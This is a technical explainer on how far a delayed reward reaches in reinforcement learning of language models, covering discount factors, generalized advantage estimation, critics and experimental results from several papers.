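# Measuring the effective horizon of reinforcement learning objectives for language models

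## Background: how a reward reaches earlier tokens, and three ways to count the distance

Reinforcement learning trains a system on scores for its actions, while supervised training gives it correct answers to copy. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. The model writes something, a program or a second model scores it, and an update to the model's weights makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The score usually arrives late. A model may write thousands of tokens (word fragments) before anything checks its answer, and a coding agent may run dozens of commands before a test suite passes or fails.

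Researchers call the problem of linking a late reward to earlier choices *credit assignment*. The effective horizon of a training run is the longest distance between a choice and a later reward at which the reward can still change the choice's probability. This distance is the same whether one measures backwards from the reward or forwards from the choice. A few settings in the training algorithm determine it, along with where the developers start and stop adding up rewards.

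### Text generation as a sequence of decisions

The standard formal model here is the Markov decision process, in which a system in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The reward and new state depend only on the current state and action. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) gives a compact version for language models. The state sₜ is the prompt plus every token written so far, and the action aₜ is the next token. The policy π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model gives to that token in that state. Each transition simply appends the token to the old state. The response ends when the model produces its end-of-sequence token. The model receives a reward R at that point, and every earlier token earns zero. A cap on length ensures that the response ends.

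An *episode* is the stretch of interaction whose rewards the trainer adds into one total. For a chatbot that answers one question, the episode is one response. A *terminal reward* is an episode's only reward, given at the end.

The same scheme extends to agents. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an episode alternates between the model's outputs and replies from an environment such as a search engine or a code runner. An output and the reply to it form one *environment step*, or turn. The reply becomes part of the state, because the model reads it before writing more. Its tokens are not actions, since the model did not choose them and training does not adjust their probability. Only the last token of the last output gets the reward. Tool replies also add randomness from outside the model (a web page may have changed since yesterday),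 whereas appending a token adds none.

The unit of action can be a single token or a whole response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes both the token-level view and a "bandit" view, in which the whole response is one action with one score. In the bandit view, a 5,000-token response has a horizon of one step. Both views can describe the same training run, so a horizon means very little unless its unit is stated.

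### The policy gradient and its parts

Training tries to raise J(θ), the average reward that the model earns when its weights are θ. To do so it needs the gradient of J, the direction in which to move the weights. The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of all the model's tokens in it, times the probabilities of whatever the environment replied. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms then drop out, since they do not depend on θ, and this is left:

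∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ R · ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here E is the average over sampled episodes, and ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes token aₜ more likely in state sₜ. A reward at the end reaches the first token only because the trainer multiplies every token's gradient by the reward after the episode is scored.

The raw reward R is a poor multiplier, though. If scores run from 0 to 1, training pushes up the probability of every token in every episode with a positive score, including the bad tokens, and better choices become more likely than worse ones only over many samples. Trainers therefore replace R with a quantity that compares the action with the alternatives.

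The *return* Gₜ is the sum of the rewards from time t onwards, Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …, where the *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each unit of delay. Language model training usually sets γ = 1. With one terminal reward the return is then the same number R at every token. The *value* V(s) is the return to expect from state s if the model carries on as it normally would, and a *critic* is a network that learns to predict it. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, the critic is an extra copy of the language model that outputs a number at each token. Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s. The *advantage* is the difference, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s): how much better this token is than the policy's average choice at that point. With γ = 1 the gradient becomes

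∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ A(sₜ, aₜ) · ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The swap is valid because the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero over the model's own choices in any state. Subtracting a number that does not depend on the action therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged. For the same reason, rewards that came before an action drop out of its multiplier, so a token's credit depends only on what follows it. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note that the advantage gives almost the lowest variance of any possible multiplier. The true advantage is unknown, so the trainer has to estimate it.

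One ingredient of most estimates is the *TD residual* (TD for temporal difference), which is the reward at a step plus the change in the critic's prediction across that step:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

If the critic is exactly right, the TD residual equals the advantage on average, and it equals the advantage exactly when transitions are deterministic, as they are inside a response. Suppose γ = 1 and a four-token response has a correct final answer, so R = 1. The critic's predictions before each token are 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8.

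| Token | Critic's prediction before it | TD residual | Return minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | +0.2 | +0.2 |

The last two columns both estimate the advantage. For any token, the TD residuals from there to the end add up to the figure in the last column, because the predictions in between cancel. The two estimates disagree about token 2. Training on the TD residual would make this token less likely, because the chance of success fell from 0.6 to 0.3, while training on the return would make it more likely, because the response succeeded. If the critic is right, the TD residual is correct every time, while the estimate from the return is correct only as an average over many continuations. If the critic is wrong, the TD residual may be permanently wrong.

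### The objective horizon and the estimator horizon

That small example has two horizons. The *objective horizon* is the span of rewards in the quantity that training is meant to maximize. Here it is the whole response, whichever column the trainer uses, because the goal is a correct final answer. The *estimator horizon* is the distance over which observed rewards, as opposed to the critic's predictions of them, carry appreciable weight in the advantage. It is also the whole response with the last column, but with the TD residual alone, the observed reward of 1 enters only the estimate for token 4, and the estimates for tokens 1 to 3 depend only on the critic's predictions. Using the critic's prediction in place of later rewards is called *bootstrapping*.

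The gap can be enormous in real training. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, describe a common configuration for models that reason at length before answering. The reward is terminal and γ = 1, so the objective counts a correct answer in full no matter how many tokens precede it. The advantages, however, come from generalized advantage estimation, which adds up later TD residuals with weights that shrink by a factor λ per token, and λ = 0.95 is a usual default. The *credit weight* of a reward or residual is the factor that multiplies it in an earlier action's advantage. At a distance of 100 tokens this weight is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, and at 1,000 tokens it is around 5 × 10⁻²³. So any influence of the final score on the early part of a long response has to pass through the critic. Yuan and colleagues give this decay as one of two reasons training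 collapsed in their runs on competition mathematics.

Training with a short estimator horizon can still account for distant outcomes. An accurate critic predicts the final outcome, so a token that improves the odds of a correct answer 10,000 tokens later gets credit immediately. Schulman and colleagues point out that setting λ below 1 biases the gradient only when the critic is inaccurate. A short estimator horizon therefore relies on the critic, and training can suffer badly when the critic is wrong.

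The discount factor γ can be part of the objective or part of the estimator. Many textbooks put it in the objective, so later rewards count for less. Schulman and colleagues keep the objective undiscounted and use γ only to reduce noise in the estimate, accepting some bias. A value of 0.99 in a configuration file does not show which use its author intended.

### Tokens, steps and consequences

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug. It works for 50 environment steps, reading files, editing code and running commands, and writes 400 tokens in each step. At the end, a test suite runs and produces the only reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Other people then use the repaired code for a year.

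With no discount, the objective horizon is 20,000 tokens, or 50 steps. Neither count includes the text that the tools sent back. The example has a typical number of steps for an agent episode, but relatively few tokens. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts agent episodes at 10 to more than 100 turns, with total token counts that routinely reach 100,000 to 500,000. One setup it cites, on a benchmark of real software issues, averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

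With γ = 1, the choice between tokens and steps doesn't change the objective. Ren and colleagues prove that the two descriptions give the same return, and that the gradient of a whole output's log-probability is the sum of the gradients of its tokens' log-probabilities. The choice matters a great deal once credit shrinks with distance. If credit is multiplied by 0.99 at each step, the first step still receives about 0.61 of the final reward, but if the same factor applies at each token, the first token receives only about 5 × 10⁻⁸⁸ of it.

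Some evidence suggests that steps are the more natural unit for agents. Ren and colleagues studied a critic's predictions in 2,048 episodes from one training run of a search agent. In the median episode, differences between the averages of whole turns made up 89.5% of the variance in those predictions, so little of it came from changes within a turn. This result covers only one agent and one critic, and a critic can misjudge which moment changed an episode's outcome. But it fits the common-sense view that a search result or a failed command changes the expected outcome more than the next word does. Tokens still matter, because the update has to adjust the probability of each one and because, as Zhang observes, identifying the critical turn is a separate problem from identifying which tokens within it mattered.

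The year of use is a different kind of distance. A patch that repairs the general fault and a patch that hard-codes the single input the tests try will both pass, so both have a return of 1 and nothing in the gradient distinguishes them. If the second patch corrupts somebody's data in month eight, the return has no term for that event because the episode ended at step 50.

If we add a test with a second input, the hard-coded patch fails, its return drops to 0, and training pushes against it. The reward now reflects part of the year of later use, but only through a test at step 50 that stands in for that use. A reviewer who marks down fragile code does the same by predicting later problems. The year therefore affects training only to the extent that the tests or the reviewer reflect it, and there is no rate for converting months into tokens. Doubling the length of the episode while keeping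 the same tests would not capture any more of the year.

### Why the number matters

Training can directly reward a delayed result only if it falls within the objective horizon. Such a result can raise or lower the probability of the choices that led to it. A result outside the horizon can matter only through something inside the horizon that correlates with it, as with the second test. To find out whether a training run put direct pressure on an agent to care about month eight, the first things to check are where the episode stopped and what the score measured.

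Distance also makes learning noisy. Schulman and colleagues explain that the variance of the gradient estimate grows with the time horizon, because the effect of one action gets mixed up with the effects of the actions before and after it. In the bug-fixing example, one pass or fail is the feedback for 20,000 token choices. Zhang gives the example of a wrong tool call at turn 3, which gets the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it if every action shares the episode's score. The number of episodes needed to tell an effect from chance grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so a step that raises the pass rate by 2 percentage points takes about a hundred times as many episodes to detect as one that raises it by 20. Most steps in a long episode probably have small effects.

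Each of those episodes also takes more compute, since the trainer must run all 50 steps to get one score. Lambert describes generation as the bottleneck in training reasoning models, whose answers can take from 10,000 to over 100,000 tokens. In synchronized systems, one slow answer can leave most of the hardware idle until it finishes. Engineers accept a shorter estimator horizon for this reason. Yuan and colleagues blame the decay for part of the collapse, but they lengthen the reach only for the critic. They keep λ = 0.95 for the policy on the grounds that it then converges faster for the same compute.

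The horizon does not by itself determine how far ahead the trained model plans. It describes which results change the weights, whereas planning is something the model does with the weights it has. Reinforcement learning on language models starts from a pretrained network that may well already be able to write a five-year plan. A run whose episodes last a single 400-token response can reward good five-year plans if the grader scores them highly. Conversely, an agent scored after 50 steps may learn habits, such as running the tests before changing anything, that raise its score at step 50 without the agent representing step 50 at all. The length of the training episodes also does not settle whether a model's goals can extend past them.

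## Undiscounted returns within a response, and what a discount changes

When a response earns one reward R at the end and the trainer applies no discount, the return is R at every token. A choice 8,000 tokens before the answer therefore has the same return as the choice right before it, and the objective horizon is the whole response, however long it is.

If the trainer treats each response as its own episode, the horizon ends when the response does. If the user writes back an hour later to say that the advice was wrong, the complaint does not change the return of the response that gave the advice.

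### Why trainers leave the discount out

Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, describe γ = 1 as a common choice in language model training, used to avoid penalizing long completions relative to short ones. The configuration Yuan and colleagues describe also has γ = 1. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, used it when they compared different starting points for reinforcement learning. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the critic with a comparison among several responses to the same prompt, normally gives every token in a response the same credit, as if γ were 1. Recent work such as *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (Chawla, Salvi and Baidya, 2026) still uses that version as the baseline.

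The reward structure behind this practice predates reasoning models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to write summaries that people prefer, and the models received a quality score only after completing each summary.

There are two more reasons not to discount rewards within a response. A discount keeps the sum of rewards finite in a task that never ends, but a response has a maximum length, so its sum is finite anyway. Also, if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average undiscounted return is the model's accuracy, as Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. Training with a discount would maximize something other than accuracy.

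Leaving length out of the reward can lower accuracy, though. Yeo and colleagues trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Both models' reasoning grew longer until it reached the limit of their 16,000-token context window, and accuracy fell because many responses did not fit. The share of overlong responses levelled off below 100%, which Yeo and colleagues take as a sign that the limit itself acted as a length penalty.

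### The reward-response function and the 1/(1−γ) rule

To see what a discount removes, it helps to split an action's advantage by distance. Schulman and colleagues define a response function χ ("response" here means reaction, not a model's output):

χ(l; sₜ, aₜ) = E[rₜ₊ₗ | sₜ, aₜ] − E[rₜ₊ₗ | sₜ]

This is how much the action aₜ changes the expected reward l steps later, compared with the policy's average choice in that state. Q(s, a) with a discount is the sum of the first expectation over all distances, each term multiplied by γˡ, and V(s) is the same sum for the second expectation. Subtracting one from the other gives

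A(sₜ, aₜ) = χ(0) + γχ(1) + γ²χ(2) + …

The discount multiplies χ by a weight γˡ that shrinks with the distance l, while χ itself stays the same. When γ is close to 1, ln γ is about −(1−γ), so γˡ is about e^(−(1−γ)l). The weight is therefore about e⁻¹, or 0.37, at a distance of 1/(1−γ) steps, and about 0.007 at five times that distance. It fades gradually, but effects much further away than 1/(1−γ) steps practically vanish from the advantage.

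| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Weight at 100 tokens | Weight at 1,000 tokens | Weight at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 1 | no limit | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whether this does any harm depends on χ. Schulman and colleagues reason that the error is small if an action's effect on rewards dies out within about 1/(1−γ) steps. Their simulated walking robots seem to fit that condition. The two-legged robot earned a reward at every 0.01-second step, largely for forward speed. Values of γ between 0.99 and 0.995 worked best, which corresponds to one or two seconds of walking. A badly placed foot presumably affects the robot's speed within that time.

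When a response receives a single 0-or-1 reward at its end, χ(l) is the change in the probability that the response ends correctly exactly l tokens later. Summing χ(l) over all l gives the change in the probability of success. For an early token in a long response, nearly all of χ may lie thousands of tokens away, and a γ of 0.99 then removes nearly all of that token's advantage.

Suppose a token begins a 500-token check that doesn't change the chance of success. χ is negative at the distances where the response would otherwise have ended, and positive 500 tokens further on. These parts cancel when γ = 1, but any γ below 1 gives more weight to the nearer, negative part, so training makes the check less likely.

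### Discounting the goal or discounting the estimate

A discount in the objective and a discount in the estimator give different multipliers for the same response. If the goal itself is discounted, training maximizes the average of γᵀR, and the policy gradient is

E[ Σₜ γᵀR · ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Every token in the response has the same multiplier, γᵀR. With γ = 0.999 and a correct response of 1,000 tokens, it is about 0.37. The discount reduces the credit for a long response as a whole without favouring the tokens near the end.

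Schulman and colleagues instead use the discount in the estimator, where token t's multiplier is γᵀ⁻ᵗR before the trainer subtracts a baseline. In the same response, this multiplier rises from 0.37 at the first token to almost 1 at the last. The discounted objective also multiplies token t's gradient by γᵗ, which their estimator leaves out.

The estimator version is meant to reduce noise. This makes sense for a walking robot, because rewards in the next second depend heavily on the current step, while rewards ten seconds later add mostly noise. But when the only reward comes at the end of a response, there are no nearer rewards to use instead. For a token 1,000 places from the end, γ = 0.99 multiplies both the signal and the noise by 0.00004, so the signal-to-noise ratio for that token doesn't improve and the model learns from it far more slowly. Schulman and colleagues also note that γ below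 1 biases the gradient even when the critic is perfect. In this case, the bias includes a preference for short responses, whether or not the engineer intended it.

### How a discount puts a price on length

Suppose a model has reached a probable solution. It can answer in 100 more tokens with a 60% chance of being right, or check its work first and finish in 600 tokens with an 80% chance. With γ = 1, the values are 0.6 and 0.8, so training favours checking. With γ = 0.999, they are about 0.54 and 0.44, so training favours answering without checking. With γ = 0.9999, they are about 0.59 and 0.75, and training favours checking again. The two options have equal value near γ = 0.9994.

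Ayoub and colleagues build their case for discounting on the range above such break-even points. A policy is *Blackwell optimal*, after the mathematician David Blackwell, if it is the best policy for every γ sufficiently close to 1. The argument for why such a policy exists runs as follows. Responses have a maximum length H, so the difference between two policies' discounted returns is a polynomial in γ of degree at most H − 1. Unless it is zero everywhere, a polynomial like that crosses zero only a finite number of times. If there are finitely many policies to compare, there is a last crossing before γ = 1, and beyond it the ranking never changes again. (A neural network can represent infinitely many policies, so the proof considers deployed models that always pick their likeliest token, of which there are finitely many.)

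What the winner looks like follows from an approximation. If p is a policy's chance of success and L is the average length of its successful responses, then for γ near 1 the discounted return is roughly

p · (1 − (1−γ)(L − 1))

As γ approaches 1, the length term becomes too small to outweigh any difference in p, so it matters only between policies with equal p. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest accuracy available and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct responses. Wrong answers are worth 0 at any length, so the discount does not penalize long ones. Ayoub and colleagues treat a small fixed penalty per token as equivalent to discounting, but a penalty on every response would apply to wrong answers too.

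The theorem guarantees only that length breaks ties between equally accurate policies. Once γ is close enough to 1, a slightly more accurate policy still ranks higher even if its responses are ten times longer. The paper gives an upper bound on the last crossing, but the bound depends on the number of possible states, which here are all the token sequences the model could write. That number is so large that the bound doesn't help in choosing γ. In practice, Ayoub and colleagues suggest lowering γ until training accuracy starts to drop.

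They trained with GRPO, using a reward of γᴷ times the correctness score, plus a separate score for formatting, where K counts only the tokens in the reasoning part. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell by 0.5 to 1%, because the model sometimes left out tags that the grader needed or dropped zeros from long numbers. Discounted runs produce shorter responses, so where it mattered they adjusted the number of responses so that both versions trained on a similar number of tokens.

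On GSM8K, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters scored 91.06% without a discount and 91.07% with one, while its average response shrank from 218 tokens to 170. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the discount lowered the same model's score from 64.80% to 64.55% and its average response length from 491 tokens to 385. For the larger Phi-4 model, the discount shortened responses on the AIME 2025 competition from 1,264 tokens to 800 and raised the score by 5 percentage points, but AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain is less than two problems. Phi-4's score on Olympiad problems fell by about one point.

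This is decent evidence that models often write more than they need. But the accuracies match partly because, for each model and dataset, Ayoub and colleagues report the discounted run with the shortest responses among those whose training accuracy was at least as good as the undiscounted run's. In a separate sweep on a smaller model, stronger discounts shortened responses and eventually reduced accuracy. These responses averaged from about a hundred tokens to a little over a thousand. A γ that barely affects accuracy at 400 tokens could reduce it substantially for a model that needs 20,000.

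### Separate discounts for separate rewards

Yeo and colleagues used two rewards, applied at different points in the response. The correctness reward came once, at the end, and varied with length along a cosine curve, so that short correct answers earned more than long correct ones and short wrong answers lost more than long wrong ones. After their model learned to pad its reasoning on hard questions, they added a penalty for repeating the same string of tokens, which they applied to the repeated tokens.

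In terms of χ, these rewards call for different treatment. The tokens responsible for a repetition are close to the penalty, while the step that makes a proof work may come thousands of tokens before the answer. Yeo and colleagues therefore changed the advantage formula in PPO to give each kind of reward its own γ, and set λ (which acts as a second discount, on the critic's errors) to 1. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already learned long reasoning from another model's output. These are the percentages of correct answers on MATH-500, a sample of the MATH test, and on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science questions:

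| γ for correctness | γ for repetition | MATH-500 | TheoremQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 50.4 | 20.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 25.7 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 26.0 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 24.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 19.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 18.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 15.6 |

The runs with an undiscounted correctness reward differ little, and the evidence for a short horizon on repetition is a difference of only a point or two. The evidence against discounting the correctness reward is much stronger. Lowering its γ made the results worse every time, and at 0.99 the model ended up worse than before reinforcement learning. The model also wrote "alternatively" more often and gave up on approaches that did not quickly lead to an answer. Yeo and colleagues call this short-term thinking and suspect that the reward reached too few of the tokens before the answer, so useful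 intermediate steps got too little credit.

That explanation is plausible, but another effect may have contributed. A discount favours shorter responses only when the final reward is positive. If a wrong answer earns a penalty, as it did here, the discount shrinks a later penalty more, so when the model is likely to fail, delaying the answer raises its expected return. Switching repeatedly between approaches is one way to delay it. The experiment cannot separate the two effects.

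### A discount that depends on the model's uncertainty

Chawla and colleagues let the discount vary from token to token. They measure the model's uncertainty about each next token as a normalized entropy H between 0 (certain) and 1 (every token equally likely), and set that token's discount to e^(−αH), where α controls the strength. They then weight each token's gradient by the product of the discounts from the start of the response up to that token.

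That product shrinks the credit of the tokens nearest the reward, because the discounts accumulate from the start of the response, whereas an ordinary discount in the estimator shrinks the credit of the tokens furthest from the reward. Early in training, the average H was 0.029 and a response had about 243 tokens, so with α = 0.5 the last token's weight would be around 0.03, while the first token kept almost all of its weight. By the end of training, the model was more certain and wrote shorter responses, and the last token's weight would be a little under a half. The name *adaptive horizon* is therefore misleading if one takes it to mean how far back a final reward reaches, since that reward still reaches the first token nearly in full.

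Chawla and colleagues recommend discounting only the responses that score below their group's average. They tested this on GSM8K with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The smaller model finished at 68.6%, compared with 66.0% for plain GRPO, but it trained for 180 steps instead of 150, and the margin of error was about 4 points. The larger model finished at 84.6% with either method. The untrained model also scored 84.6% before Chawla and colleagues lowered that baseline by 1.5 points to allow for differences in prompt format.

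The paper's main claim is that rewards fluctuated 3.6 times less during training of the larger model. All runs used a single random seed. For plain GRPO, the results list the same variance at both model sizes, to the last digit, and the same average divergence from the starting model. Separate runs would almost never agree that closely, so at least one of those entries is probably a mistake, and the comparison may depend on it.

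### Whether the horizon is a setting at all

The LessWrong post *on learning to summarize*, a commentary on the work of Stiennon and colleagues, led to a short exchange about whether such training has a horizon to set. The post's author had suggested an alternative with rewards from hand-made annotations and a horizon of 1, and remarked that OpenAI's method had no horizon as such, since its episodes had a fixed duration and a reward only at the end. A commenter disagreed, arguing that some hyperparameter must control how many steps credit assignment has to cover. The commenter said that this hyperparameter was the length of the text in OpenAI's method and 1 in the author's proposal, and that nothing else would have to change.

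The author replied that a horizon is a meaningful choice only when rewards arrive during the episode, as in Atari games. With one final reward, as in Go, the timing of the reward determines the horizon. One could still include a horizon in the equations, but would have no reason to make it shorter than the episode. If OpenAI had set it to 1 and changed nothing else, only the last token would have received credit, so the model's behavior before that token would not have changed. The commenter accepted this.

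The commenter was right that the setting exists and has effects. Yeo and colleagues kept the discount on repetition fixed at 0.99 and lowered only the discount factor on a correctness reward given once, at the end. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 57.8% to 55.2%, and then to 47.9%. But the claim that nothing else would have to change is wrong, for the reason the author gave. The last token of a complete response is the end-of-sequence token, so a horizon of 1 would train the model only on when to stop.

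The author's position depends on the fixed duration. If all responses had the same length T, discounting the objective would only multiply every score by the same factor, γᵀ. Real responses differ in length, so γᵀ changes which of them score best. Ayoub and colleagues wanted shorter answers, so they had good reason to set γ below 1. Their gain came from penalizing length rather than from a shorter horizon, because their trainer gave every token in a response the same discounted score. The runs by Yeo and colleagues support the author on the narrower question of whether it helps to cut early tokens off from a final reward.

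## Generalized advantage estimation: how far observed rewards reach

PPO can estimate a token's advantage from the reward the response earned, from the critic's predictions, or from both. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) mixes the two, and its parameter λ sets the proportions.

### From one residual to a weighted sum

The TD residual δₜ contains one observed reward and then relies on the critic. Schulman and colleagues start from a family of estimates that wait k steps before relying on it:

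Aₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ = δₜ + γδₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹δₜ₊ₖ₋₁ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ) − V(sₜ)

The predictions in between cancel. What remains is k observed rewards, one prediction at the far end, and the current prediction. A larger k depends less on the critic and picks up more noise from whatever happened during those k steps. GAE doesn't commit to one k. It averages over all of them, and each estimate gets λ times the weight of the one before:

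Aₜ = (1−λ)(Aₜ⁽¹⁾ + λAₜ⁽²⁾ + λ²Aₜ⁽³⁾ + …)

The factor 1−λ makes the weights add up to 1. To simplify the sum, take one residual, δₜ₊ₗ, and ask where it occurs. It is in every estimate with k greater than l, always with the factor γˡ, and the weights of those estimates add up to λˡ. So

Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) gives the finite form of this average, which applies because a response has a last token. If D tokens remain, counting the current one, the estimate that runs to the end of the response gets all the remaining weight, λᴰ⁻¹. The final residual has the same weight and is the only one that contains a terminal reward.

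The sum reduces to δₜ at λ = 0 and to the return minus V(sₜ) at λ = 1. In the four-token example from the background, the residuals were +0.1, −0.3, +0.5 and +0.2, so the advantage of token 2 is −0.3 + 0.5λ + 0.2λ². This equals −0.3 at λ = 0, zero at λ = 0.5, and +0.4 at λ = 1. The response and the critic are the same in each case, so λ alone determines whether training makes the token more or less likely.

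### Where the missing weight goes

With γ = 1 and the usual λ = 0.95, the weights in a long response add up to 20 and halve every 13.5 tokens. One might conclude that the model cannot learn from anything that happens more than a hundred tokens later. But suppose n tokens follow the current one and the only reward is R, at the end. The same formula then becomes

Aₜ = λⁿR + (1−λ)[V(sₜ₊₁) + λV(sₜ₊₂) + … + λⁿ⁻¹V(sₜ₊ₙ)] − V(sₜ)

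The weights on R and on the later predictions add up to 1, so as the weight on R shrinks to zero, the total weight on the predictions grows to 1. These predictions are themselves estimates of R. Lowering λ therefore does not change the objective horizon.

Whether an early token gets the right credit depends on how accurately and how soon the critic's value estimates reflect the token's effect. Suppose a token raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.3 to 0.7, with 5,000 tokens still to come. An accurate critic's estimate rises immediately, which produces a residual of +0.4, and later residuals average zero. In terms of the reward-response function χ, the critic has moved the token's whole effect to distance zero. Now suppose the critic's estimate rises only 50 tokens before the end, when the answer is almost written out. The +0.4 then appears 4,950 tokens late, where λ = 0.95 gives it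 a weight of around 10⁻¹¹⁰, so the token gets effectively no credit for it. With λ = 1 the token gets full credit in both cases, but its advantage estimate also includes the noise from the tokens in between.

An error in the critic's estimate V(sₜ) adds noise to the gradient but no bias, because V(sₜ) is only a baseline. An error in a later prediction biases the gradient if the size of the error depends on which token the model chose. For example, if the critic overestimates the value of confident-sounding derivations, training with λ below 1 will favour them even when their answers are wrong.

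### Training the critic on its own predictions

The critic also needs training targets, and a common choice is Aₜ + V(sₜ), which is the formula above without its last term. With λ = 0.95, the target for an early token consists almost entirely of the critic's existing predictions for later tokens, on average 20 tokens ahead. Unless the critic generalizes from late positions to early ones, information about the reward moves back only about 20 tokens per round of training and would take about 500 rounds to cross a 10,000-token response.

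Yuan and colleagues therefore use λ = 1 for the critic alone, which makes every token's target the final reward, and call this decoupled GAE. They argue that a critic tolerates noisy targets better than a policy gradient does, because a critic only has to fit an average. They also offer a proof that using different λ values for the critic and the policy adds no bias to the policy gradient. However, the proof removes only V(sₜ). The later predictions remain in the estimate, and their errors still affect it.

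Yuan and colleagues also attribute PPO's collapse to how the critic is initialized. Developers often initialize it from a reward model, which has learned to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. The critic's predictions then rise along a response even if the reasoning isn't improving. This makes the residuals positive, and they accumulate most in the advantages of early tokens, which Yuan and colleagues argue is why responses shrink. They fix it by training the critic on responses from a frozen policy before the policy starts to learn. The central challenge in *Li²SAO* (2026) is the same kind of problem, the GAE errors of a critic that starts without this training.

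Their method, VC-PPO, combines this pretraining with decoupled GAE. They tested it on a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, using AIME problems and a context of about 8,000 tokens. Plain PPO scored 5.6%, and the full method scored 41.9%. With the critic's λ fixed at 1, they then varied the policy's λ:

| Policy's λ | Sum of weights | Weight of the reward at 1,000 tokens | AIME score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
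| 0.9 | 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.00004 | 41.9 |
| 1.0 | no limit | 1 | 29.4 |

This is good evidence that a short estimator horizon doesn't stop a model from learning long reasoning. With λ = 0.95, the observed reward effectively reaches only the last hundred tokens or so, yet that run scored 12 points higher than the run in which the reward reached every token, probably because its advantage estimates were less noisy. Yuan and colleagues write the variance of the advantage as a sum in which each residual's variance is multiplied by λ²ˡ. If the residuals are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the variance of the first token's advantage in an 8,000-token response is about 780 times as large at λ = 1 as at λ = 0.95.

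The evidence for decoupling is weaker than it looks. Without decoupling, the score was 29.4%, and Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to reward decay in the critic's targets. But that run's scores exactly match those of the run with a policy λ of 1.0 on both AIME measures and a science benchmark, and differ only on a coding benchmark. The run "without decoupling" may have used λ = 1 for both networks. If so, the drop came from noise in the policy's advantages, and no run in the paper isolates the effect of the decay.

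The sweep also has a large gap between λ = 0.99 and λ = 1. At the start of an 8,192-token response, the observed reward has a weight of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ with λ = 0.99 and 1 with λ = 1. *Le Critique* (2026) lists Yuan and colleagues' study among several that compared λ = 1 only with values too low to preserve the final reward's signal. Its own test included λ ≈ 0.999888, which leaves the first of 8,192 tokens about 40% of that signal, and it concludes that a coarse sweep can easily miss a narrow but important range just below 1.

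### Making λ depend on length

A fixed λ also gives the first token of a long response far less of the final residual than the first token of a short one. *VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, the company where Yuan and colleagues did their work, introduces a λ that depends on the response's length L. The idea is to make the sum of the weights proportional to the length:

1/(1−λ) = αL, which gives λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

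The constant α controls the trade-off between bias and noise. At the first token, the weight of the final residual is about (1 − 1/(αL))ᴸ. When αL is large, the logarithm of this weight, L · ln(1 − 1/(αL)), is close to −1/α, so the weight is close to e^(−1/α), which does not depend on L. More generally, at a token that is a fraction f of the response away from the end, the weight is about e^(−f/α).

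The table applies this to four values of α. *VAPO* uses 0.05. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (Gong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) used 0.2 for a comparison run, and *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) settled on 0.4. The table also includes 1.5, the value at which half the reward reaches the first token.

| α | λ at 1,000 tokens | λ at 10,000 tokens | Final residual's weight at the first token | Part of the response where that weight is at least 0.1 |
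|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | last 12% |
| 0.2 | 0.995 | 0.9995 | 0.007 | last 46% |
| 0.4 | 0.9975 | 0.99975 | 0.08 | last 92% |
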